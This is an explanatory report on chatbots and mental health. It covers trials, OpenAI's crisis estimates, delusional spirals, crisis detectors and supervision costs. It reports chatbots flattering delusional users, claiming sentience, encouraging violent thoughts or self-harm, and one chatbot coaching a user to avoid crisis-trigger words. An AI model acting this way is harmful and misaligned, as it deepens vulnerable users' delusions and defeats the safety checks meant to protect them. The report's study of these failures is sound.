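A conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood, at least briefly. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people talk to a chatbot about three emotional topics, for around five minutes each. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on the same set of topics. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic. The people who talked to the chatbot were happier than those who journaled on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest for painful subjects such as depression and guilt.

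The chatbot's tone seems to have helped. It followed the participant's mood but was usually more cheerful. When a participant's messages scored 2 out of 10 for positive tone, the chatbot's scored about 5, based on the researchers' fitted line. On painful topics, participants' messages became more positive as the conversation went on.

The journal group, though, spent only about a minute on each topic and wrote 12 words on average. Someone who had just described a humiliation in her journal rated her happiness almost immediately, while someone in the chatbot group had several more minutes to recover. That extra time may explain some of the chatbot's advantage. The researchers also measured happiness only in the moment, so the result can't show whether anyone felt better the next day.

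### Whom people want to talk to next

People who feel better after talking to a chatbot may go back to it instead of to a friend. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a person, regardless of their preference. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other, and the person was another participant. The AI and the person both had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

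Among the 944 people in the analysis, AI support got better ratings than human support only from those who had chosen AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally wanted a person. People who use ChatGPT because they can't reach anyone else could therefore come to prefer it.

Shi and colleagues also reanalysed the 981-person trial and found the same kind of shift over a month. Participants came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for discussing personal issues, but only when their conversations turned personal. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that personal conversations went with less emotional dependence, because preference and dependence are different measures. Someone can decide that ChatGPT is the easiest place to take a problem without feeling distressed when it's unavailable.

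People who say on a questionnaire that they prefer Claude to a human listener may still spend as much time with friends as before. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already socialised little, but the effect was small and was one of many subgroup results. The human listeners in Shi and colleagues' experiments were strangers, so participants who preferred Claude to them might still prefer a relative to Claude.

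### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from November 2026 with the comparison that Fang and colleagues' trial lacked. The researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

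Loneliness fell slightly more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the control group, with an effect size of 0.10. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly compared with the control group's.

Most participants weren't confiding in ChatGPT. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A general assistant may therefore make people lonelier by answering practical questions, even if they never tell it how they feel. A chatbot that only provided therapy would have less opportunity to replace these exchanges.

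The participants knew which group they were in, and many probably expected a break from technology to be good for them. Zhao and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference in loneliness (0.16) two weeks after the break ended, but by then 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the control group had stopped answering. People who depend heavily on ChatGPT for emotional support may also have refused to give it up for $40 a week, so the trial can't show what would happen to them without it.

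### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Experiments with a few hundred volunteers will usually miss rare events. OpenAI can look for them across all of ChatGPT's users, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how many showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the minimum given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

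| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. If the shares had stayed the same, the company's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 would have included about 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning.

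These are counts of conversations that OpenAI's software flagged, and false alarms are a serious problem when the behavior being counted is rare. Suppose 500 users in a million are planning suicide. A detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people. It has flagged about 1,400 users, or 0.14%, and fewer than three in ten of them are planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Its software also misses people, especially those who never say anything explicit, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

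A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if they were different users each week, it would be close to 8%.

The estimates show that a great many people in danger are talking to ChatGPT, though nobody screened them first. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some now tell ChatGPT about them because they are afraid to tell anyone else.

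### Chat logs from people with delusions

Chat logs show what a chatbot said to people who came to harm. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people, 391,562 messages in all. Some participants answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Several had already appeared in news reports.

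The researchers listed 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a Gemini model to check every message for them. Human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and the model agreed with them almost as much.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Chatbots usually acknowledged the feelings of users who mentioned suicide, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. One user, who had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

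These percentages describe 19 very unusual users. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so everyone in the sample had them, and the study didn't compare them with ordinary users. If chatbots also flatter ordinary users in 80% of messages, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 became delusional when millions of others didn't.

Claims of sentience and declarations of love were much more common in longer conversations, but cause and effect are hard to separate in the logs. Moore and colleagues note that such messages might keep people talking, but people who talk for longer might also be more likely to reach them. Still, the logs show that the chatbots took part in these users' delusions and were not merely the subject of them.

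### A woman who looked for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace him and that nobody could have downloaded his full consciousness. She kept pressing through another sleepless night, gave it more details about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces he had left online and told her tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As her belief grew, it told her "You're not crazy". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

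Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she left after seven days. But she had several other risk factors:

- She had hardly slept.
- She was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).
- She had a history of depression and anxiety.
- She described herself as having long been prone to "magical thinking".

Three months later she became delusional again. Her psychiatrist had by then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept badly while travelling, and she was talking to ChatGPT extensively. She was now using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

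The second episode suggests that she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT played a role in the first. Pierre and colleagues reviewed her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped her delusions form. An outside neuropsychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University, thought it unlikely that ChatGPT was the only cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Both views can be right, since lack of sleep might have made her vulnerable and ChatGPT might have reassured her when a friend would have told her to go to bed.

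### How agreement can strengthen a belief

The usual explanation for cases like this is a feedback loop:

1. The user mentions a belief that she holds only weakly, perhaps that her colleagues are plotting against her.
2. A sycophantic chatbot agrees, or says that her suspicion makes sense.
3. She counts this as evidence, as she might if a well-informed friend had agreed, and becomes more confident.
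4. She states the belief more firmly in her next message, and the chatbot's reply builds on what she has said.

Probability theory shows how quickly this could work. When someone hears that a chatbot agrees with her, her odds should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(it agrees if she is right) / P(it agrees if she is wrong)

Say she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, so each agreement doubles her odds. Her confidence rises from 20% to 33%, then 50%, 67%, 80% and, after the fifth agreement, 89%:

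(1/4) × 2⁵ = 8, and 8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

She is wrong to use a factor of two. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not there was a plot, the correct factor is 1, and she should still put the chance at 20%. She also treats five replies as five independent opinions, when they all come from one chatbot responding to her own account.

Other people can interrupt the loop. Suppose she tells a trusted colleague, whose doubts cut her odds to a quarter of what they were. Her confidence falls from 89% to 67%, and she has a reason to look for better evidence. Someone who has stopped talking to other people doesn't get that correction.

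*Technological folie à deux* examines both directions of the feedback loop between user and chatbot. The researchers had one copy of a small OpenAI model play an employee with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This demonstrates the mechanism between two language models. But the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a real employee might have lost interest or talked to someone she trusted.

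The paper also explains why some people may be more vulnerable. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. In the example, they would multiply the odds by five or ten instead of two. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, so they may have fewer chances to hear that they are wrong.

### A rational user can still be misled

In the example above, the user makes an obvious error by treating flattery as evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether someone who reasons perfectly could be misled too. In their model, the chatbot supplies facts rather than simply agreeing, and the user updates her beliefs from them by the rules of probability.

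The user starts out undecided, at 50%, on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices one of two opinions, and the more she believes an opinion, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. She assumes the chatbot is impartial.

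Each piece of evidence points towards the truth only 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so it multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. Reaching 99% confidence in the false belief requires odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹² ≈ 130, the user reaches that level once she has heard 12 more facts for the belief than against it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the false belief when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was sycophantic in every reply. Even a chatbot sycophantic in only one reply in ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

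Banning invented facts helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the user voices the false belief, the chance that at least one of two true facts happens to support it is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

A sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts can therefore encourage her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a chatbot that picks a fact at random. A safety test that checks only whether a chatbot's statements are accurate would miss this.

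Warning users also helps but doesn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often. She did much better, but a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above that level, the flattery became easier to detect. Ms A had worked with language models and understood the technology, but still became delusional.

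The model proves that a spiral can happen without flawed reasoning, but it can't show that most real spirals happen this way. The simulated user considers a single question, has no emotional stake in the answer, and learns about it only from the chatbot. The model also leaves out influences such as poor sleep and missing a family member.

### Twenty-two harms, few frequencies

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Digital Medicine in August, is the broadest survey of this research. It lists 22 types of harm, drawn from the 32 of its 119 articles that discuss harms in general. These include suicide and psychosis in high-risk users, emotional dependence, false information, sycophancy, bias, breaches of privacy, and the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that someone relies on.

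All 32 of these articles are conceptual, meaning they argue or speculate instead of reporting new data. Thirteen mentioned poor data security, the most common harm cited, and only one mentioned sudden shutdown. Those counts measure how much researchers worry about each harm. Diel and colleagues say it remains unclear how often the harms occur and how badly they affect users.

The more specific research has similar gaps. Of the 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested replies to written prompts or scenarios, so they can identify bad answers but not their effect on users. Six of the seven articles on psychosis were conceptual, and the seventh used test conversations. Research on dependence was mostly correlational. One study followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or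 depression. If that result holds up, some of the link between heavy reliance and poor mental health exists because people who are already anxious or depressed come to rely on chatbots.

Diel and colleagues looked only for harms, so their review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. They also note that earlier reviews mostly covered structured deployment, whereas many reported harms come from people using general assistants on their own. Supervised chatbots may look beneficial and unsupervised ones dangerous partly because researchers have asked different questions about them.

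### Why cases and lawsuits can't give a rate

To calculate how often chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to know how many users develop it, how many users there are, and how many of them would have developed it anyway. Case reports and lawsuits supply none of these numbers.

News reports and lawsuits give an unreliable count of cases because most cases never become public. A family may not know about the chatbot, or may not want a reporter to know about the illness. The cases that do become public tend to be extreme. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes a review of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises, in which coverage leaned heavily towards severe and emotional outcomes. Hudon, a psychiatrist who has reviewed media reports of this kind, notes that they are largely journalistic accounts, not systematically verified clinical data. Lawsuits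 are selected further, because a lawyer has to think a case is worth bringing, and their claims remain allegations until a court decides.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as "AI psychosis", so two of them could report very different numbers of cases from the same chat logs. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, criticise a definition broad enough to include someone whose anxiety got worse after intense chatbot use. They argue that delusions about AI, like delusions about neighbours, can occur in several disorders and may need different treatment depending on the disorder.

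The hardest number to find is how many people would have become ill anyway. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and 2 in 10,000 develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Then 20,000 users would become psychotic every year even if the assistant were harmless, and many of their delusions would probably involve it, because delusions often draw on the technology around people. If the assistant raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 2,000 more cases, and nobody could tell from a single patient's history whether she was one of them. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, a count compatible with both a harmless assistant and one that causes thousands of cases a year.

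Patient records are a better source because they don't depend on a family contacting a journalist. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' health records. The researchers found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions and may have worsened mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Moore and colleagues put the number of patients at 38, or about one in 1,400. But the search could find a case only if someone had mentioned the chatbot to a clinician who then recorded it, and the 54,000 included people who had never used one, so the true share among chatbot users could be much higher. It could also be lower if the chatbot was incidental in some of the 38 cases.

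Psychiatric services could better judge whether chatbot use contributes to psychosis by asking every patient with a first episode about their chatbot use in the months before it began, and asking similar people without psychosis the same questions. They would also need to ask about sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms, and check chat logs where patients agreed. Otherwise they might blame the chatbot when someone had started talking to it because they were already becoming ill and couldn't sleep.

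## Supervision: who reads the conversations and what they can catch

No published trial appears to have compared the same chatbot with and without human supervision, so nobody knows how much harm supervision prevents. The available studies give some idea of who would notice trouble, how soon, and how much staff time supervision would take.

| Form of supervision | Who acts | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
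| Staff read every reply | Clinicians or researchers | After the user has seen the reply |
| Software flags conversations for staff | A clinician or trained reviewer | Within minutes or hours |
| A therapist's patients use a chatbot between sessions | The therapist, if a patient shares a conversation | Often at the next session |
| Clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use | The clinician | At the next appointment |
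| Software works alone | The chatbot | Immediately |

Even in research, most chatbots have had little supervision. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots designed for mental health. Most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

### Reading every reply

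Therabot's trial had some of the closest supervision. Staff corrected the chatbot's bad replies. Hepburn writes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when software detected a possible crisis, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted the participant.

Therabot kept talking to users, even one who refused to answer the team's calls. Its developer, Nicholas Jacobson, thought ending the conversation could be more dangerous. Clare R, another chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, instead directs the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app. Neither study shows which approach is safer.

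The main advantage of having staff read every conversation is that they can catch the chatbot's bad replies. A detector that looks for signs of crisis in users' messages would probably have missed most of the 13 bad replies that Therabot's staff corrected, because it doesn't check what the chatbot says. But a correction comes after the user has read the bad advice and perhaps acted on it. The developers of another chatbot, VCounselor, avoided this delay by having trained counsellors supervise its replies in real time, which must take about as much staff time as counselling people directly.

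Staff can also read every conversation later. Campellone and colleagues reviewed all of generative Woebot's replies only after the trial had ended. Reviewing replies afterward is a good way to find a product's faults, but it can't help the person who received a faulty reply.

### What full review would cost

At Therabot's rate of 28 staff interventions per 106 users, a million users would need about 260,000 interventions every four weeks. If each took half an hour, that would be roughly 130,000 hours of work.

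The reading would take far longer. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Assume that a staff member needs 15 seconds to read a message and its reply:

260 × 15 seconds = 65 minutes per user

1,000,000 × 65 minutes ≈ 1.08 million hours

If one person can read for 130 hours in four weeks, the service would need about 8,300 readers, plus another 1,000 people to contact users. The true number could be lower, because Therabot's users had more serious symptoms than most people who chat about a bad day, or higher, because the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts.

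A clinic could have staff review every conversation. Reading and intervening would take about 73 minutes per patient every four weeks, compared with 200 minutes for four 50-minute therapy sessions. One full-time staff member could supervise about 100 patients. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale, which is surely right for a free app with a million users.

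### Letting software choose what staff read

A cheaper method is to have software scan every conversation and alert staff to the worrying ones. The best evidence on speed comes from a telehealth company whose patients message human clinicians. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023), software searched each message for words and phrases that suggested a crisis. A statistical model then scored the messages that contained any, and the system posted the riskiest to a crisis team's chat channel.

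In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which described a real crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. About two-thirds of the system's alerts were correct. On a typical day, half of the alerts reached a crisis specialist within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending the message. Before the company introduced the system, responses took more than nine hours on average. This compares a median with an average, which a few very slow responses can raise a lot, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

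The researchers report that the system caught 97.5% of crises, but the number of crises that the word search discarded is given as four in the paper's text and 28 in a table. If the table is right, the system caught about 93%. The search list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive".

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test of a chatbot that used similar alerts, with 125 adults. The chatbot came from Spring Health, the researchers' employer. Software flagged ten participants, and a clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours. None of the ten needed a phone call. Some had mentioned death in another context, such as losing a loved one.

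The researchers had deliberately set the software to flag too much, and they had excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The pilot had no emergencies, so it can't show how many the software would miss. At the same rate, a million users would generate 80,000 alerts a fortnight, so false alarms can create a lot of work.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature adds a human check to open access. When software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers are concerned, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

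ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature protects only people who have set it up, and users may not know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users she asked had ever seen it mentioned. When a colleague opened a new account and asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. Trusted Contact did not yet work by voice. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

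The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. The participants wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

### A therapist with a chatbot between sessions

A therapist who already knows a patient can judge a worrying conversation better than a stranger can. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues tried this with students at a Romanian university who had mild or moderate symptoms (*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, 2026). The students attended four weekly group therapy sessions and between sessions could talk to a chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with instructions based on the therapy the group was learning.

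Therapists could read only the conversations that students shared with them or flagged as inappropriate. Nineteen students started the course and 17 finished it. Their anxiety scores fell by an average of three points on the GAD-7. Their depression scores fell by about two points on the PHQ-9, which could be due to chance. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbot contributed to these changes.

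The typical student sent the chatbot 15 messages in about a month and shared no conversations with a therapist, which left therapists very little to supervise. Based on the published averages, the whole group shared about 31 conversations, and one student shared 26 of them. Nobody flagged a conversation as inappropriate, but the researchers had excluded students with suicidal thoughts or a current psychiatric disorder, so there may have been little to flag.

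Several students said it was easier to open up to the chatbot than to the group, because a program couldn't judge them. Some might have stopped confiding in it if a therapist had read everything. Other students thought the group had helped them much more than the chatbot, partly because they could talk to students with similar problems.

Limbic Care, a chatbot that the British National Health Service has used alongside group therapy, had closer supervision. Clinicians oversaw its use, and staff constantly monitored the conversations for harmful replies.

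### Asking patients what they tell a chatbot

Any clinician can take a minute to ask patients whether they use a chatbot. Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, recommend asking routinely. In an interview for Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried this. The clinician can then ask what helped and what didn't.

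The answers may reveal a problem unrelated to AI. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association gives the example of a patient who complains to a chatbot about their marriage to avoid a difficult conversation at home. A therapist who knew this could help the patient prepare for that conversation.

A patient who says "I talk to AI" has given a clinician too vague an answer to be useful. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* reports that between 0.21% and 4.90% of about 620,000 conversations concerned mental health, depending on how strictly the researchers defined it. *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, therefore advises them to find out whether a patient is venting or disclosing a crisis.

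Asking is sensible and takes little effort, but the recommendations to do so are not based on trial results. Asking also depends on the patient answering honestly. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT that she was suicidal but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her family learned of the conversations months later, when her friend looked through her laptop. A direct question from her therapist might have revealed the conversations, but a patient who hides suicidal thoughts may also hide that she has told a chatbot about them.

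### Software working alone

With no human involved, the software can only change what the chatbot says or shows, usually by offering a crisis line number. ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line, 988, to Rottenberg, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to connect with someone trained to assess suicide risk.

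Many chatbots fail to refer suicidal users to emergency help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care clinicians, describes a test of 29 chatbots on simulated suicidal users. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate reply, and about half failed a looser one, often because they gave no emergency contact details.

Ash's record shows the value of having more than one safeguard. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit, Ash's risk detector caught at most 85% of the known cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in nearly all the others. Hull and colleagues found no missed cases in Ash's pilot, although about five would be expected at the audit's rate, perhaps because the pilot had excluded people at acute risk.

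### Why most alarms are false

Rarity makes false alarms a problem for these alerts, just as it does for OpenAI's weekly estimates. Take a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of suicidal planning. Assume that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

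The detector also misses 150 people. Catching all 1,500 would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 13%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 57%. A developer who wants to save reviewers' time should therefore work on false alarms first.

Both accuracy figures in this example are assumptions, but several teams have published measured ones. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health company Verily. On simulated messages, it caught 99.0% of crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of other messages. In Ash's audit, a language model screened conversations, and clinicians read 600 randomly chosen ones without knowing its results. The model caught all six real cases and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports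 on a crisis detector that caught 83% of crises and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest.

The table applies these results to a group in which 0.15% are at risk.

| Detector | Crises caught | False alarms | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 90% | 1% | 12% |
| Verily's filter, simulated messages | 99% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Ash's audit model | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% | 15% |
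| Telehealth message system | 97.5% | 0.26% | 36% |
| Underserved-populations health chatbot | 83% | 2.7% | 4% |

In Verily's own test, 98% of its health chatbot's crisis flags were correct, because 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. A much smaller share would be correct in ordinary conversations, where crises are rarer. The chatbot's filter also did worse on a second set of messages, wrongly flagging 14% of those that weren't crises. At that rate, only about 1% of its flags in ordinary conversations would be correct.

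False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday use than the table suggests, because the developers measured them per message or per conversation, and each new conversation is another chance for one. With a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation, someone who has ten harmless conversations in a week has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag.

Flags still cut the staff needed for a service with a million users from 8,300 readers to about 29 reviewers, if each of the 11,335 weekly flags takes five minutes to review. False alarms also do little harm if the response is mild, such as showing a helpline number, but sending police to the homes of 10,000 people who don't need help would do serious harm.

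### Why nobody knows how much supervision helps

Comparing supervised studies with unsupervised ones can't show how much supervision helps. The meta-analysis *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* included 18 studies that combined a chatbot with some human support and eight that did not. But the studies used different chatbots for different problems, and the people providing support ranged from clinicians to schoolteachers.

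A better study design exists for other kinds of software. The protocol for *A Mobile Ecological Momentary Intervention for Reducing Experiential Avoidance* randomly assigns people to an app with or without therapist support. The app, which is not a chatbot, aims to help people who dwell on negative thoughts.

Part of the difficulty is size. Suppose 1% of unsupervised users come to serious harm and supervision would halve that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need this many people in each group:

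*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

Therabot's trial had only 210 participants, and researchers would be reluctant to leave people in danger without help. They could keep crisis alerts for everyone and randomly choose whose ordinary replies staff also read. That would test whether having staff read ordinary replies, the most expensive form of supervision, is worth the cost.

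### Privacy and the fear of being reported

One objection to supervision is that people confide in chatbots because nobody is listening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should feel as private as talking to a therapist or lawyer. Critics quoted in Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reply that human reviewers undermine the comparison. Therapists may also have to break confidentiality when someone is in immediate danger, but they must follow professional rules that don't apply to ChatGPT.

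Privacy is a stronger argument against monitoring general assistants than against monitoring in clinics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* notes that chatbots inside American clinical systems typically have to comply with health privacy law, while consumer products may have fewer safeguards. Designers can also limit what supervisors see, as the Romanian researchers did by letting students choose which conversations to share, but a therapist may then never see the most important conversation.

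Monitoring could also silence people who turned to ChatGPT because they were afraid to tell a professional, and a detector can't flag what they don't say. Participants in Therabot's supervised trial still disclosed enough to prompt safety interventions, but they had volunteered, and people who dislike being monitored may not have signed up. Researchers could test this effect cheaply by telling a random half of a chatbot's users that a clinician may read their conversations, then comparing what the two groups disclose.

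People may particularly fear an unwanted visit from the police. Before it introduced Trusted Contact, OpenAI said that human reviewers might refer serious threats against other people to the police, according to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It planned an exception for teenagers, for whom it might alert the authorities. Fox News reports that Altman acknowledged the loss of privacy.

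In the worked example, if every flag led to a police visit, 88% of the visits would be to people who weren't at risk. Having a clinician read the conversation first would prevent most of these visits, as it prevented ten unnecessary phone calls in Spring Health's pilot. A call from a care team is also much less frightening than a police officer at the door. Trusted Contact avoids the police, but a message to the wrong relative could also do harm. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists privacy breaches and failures to alert among the feature's plausible harms, but records no actual incident.

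Supervision can also give false reassurance. A clinic may assume that its patients are safe because it has received no alerts, and a patient may assume that someone is watching when nobody is. Most of these detectors look for suicide, self-harm or violence. They could easily miss someone like Ms A, whose delusions concerned her dead brother.

Some detectors are also easy to avoid. When Hepburn told a Character.AI chatbot that she was having "thoughts of not wanting to be here", the platform's crisis warning did not appear, and the chatbot advised her to avoid words that would trigger the warning. Developers can reduce this problem with detectors that consider the whole conversation, and by having staff regularly read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. Without such a sample, a clinic can count false alarms but cannot estimate how many crises it missed.

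## Session limits: how much use helps or harms

A time limit applies whether or not anyone notices a crisis, so it could protect a user who never mentions suicide and whose delusions no detector would flag. But nobody knows how long the limit should be, because in nearly every study people chose how long to talk to the chatbot, and heavy users did worse in some studies and better in others.

### Four kinds of limit

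Session limits are meant to stop a user and a chatbot from building on each other's ideas for hours, and to end the conversation before the chatbot's safeguards weaken. Users of Mental, an app aimed mainly at adult men, choose a session of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026, *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*).

A daily limit protects sleep and time with other people. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sometimes talks to a chatbot character at night "when I should be asleep". That user could get around a per-conversation limit by starting a new chat.

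A set number of sessions gives the user something to work towards and gives a clinician a natural time to check whether the chatbot is helping. An end date keeps people from continuing out of habit after they have stopped benefiting. These limits are different, since a patient with twelve sessions could use them all in a week or spread them over a year. The Israeli students who used Kai had an end date but could talk to it whenever they liked during the 12 weeks. Shoshani and colleagues report that about three-quarters of them wanted to continue afterwards.

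### How much people used chatbots in trials

| Chatbot | Use | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 6.18 hours over four or eight weeks | 46 to 93 |
| Kai | About three days a week for 12 weeks | 83 |
| Ash, in its pilot | 9.02 hours over six or ten weeks | 54 to 90 |
| ChatGPT, in the MIT and OpenAI trial | 5.32 minutes a day for four weeks | 37 |
| ChatGPT, in the comparison with ChatMind | Three sessions a week for three weeks | At least 30 (requested) |

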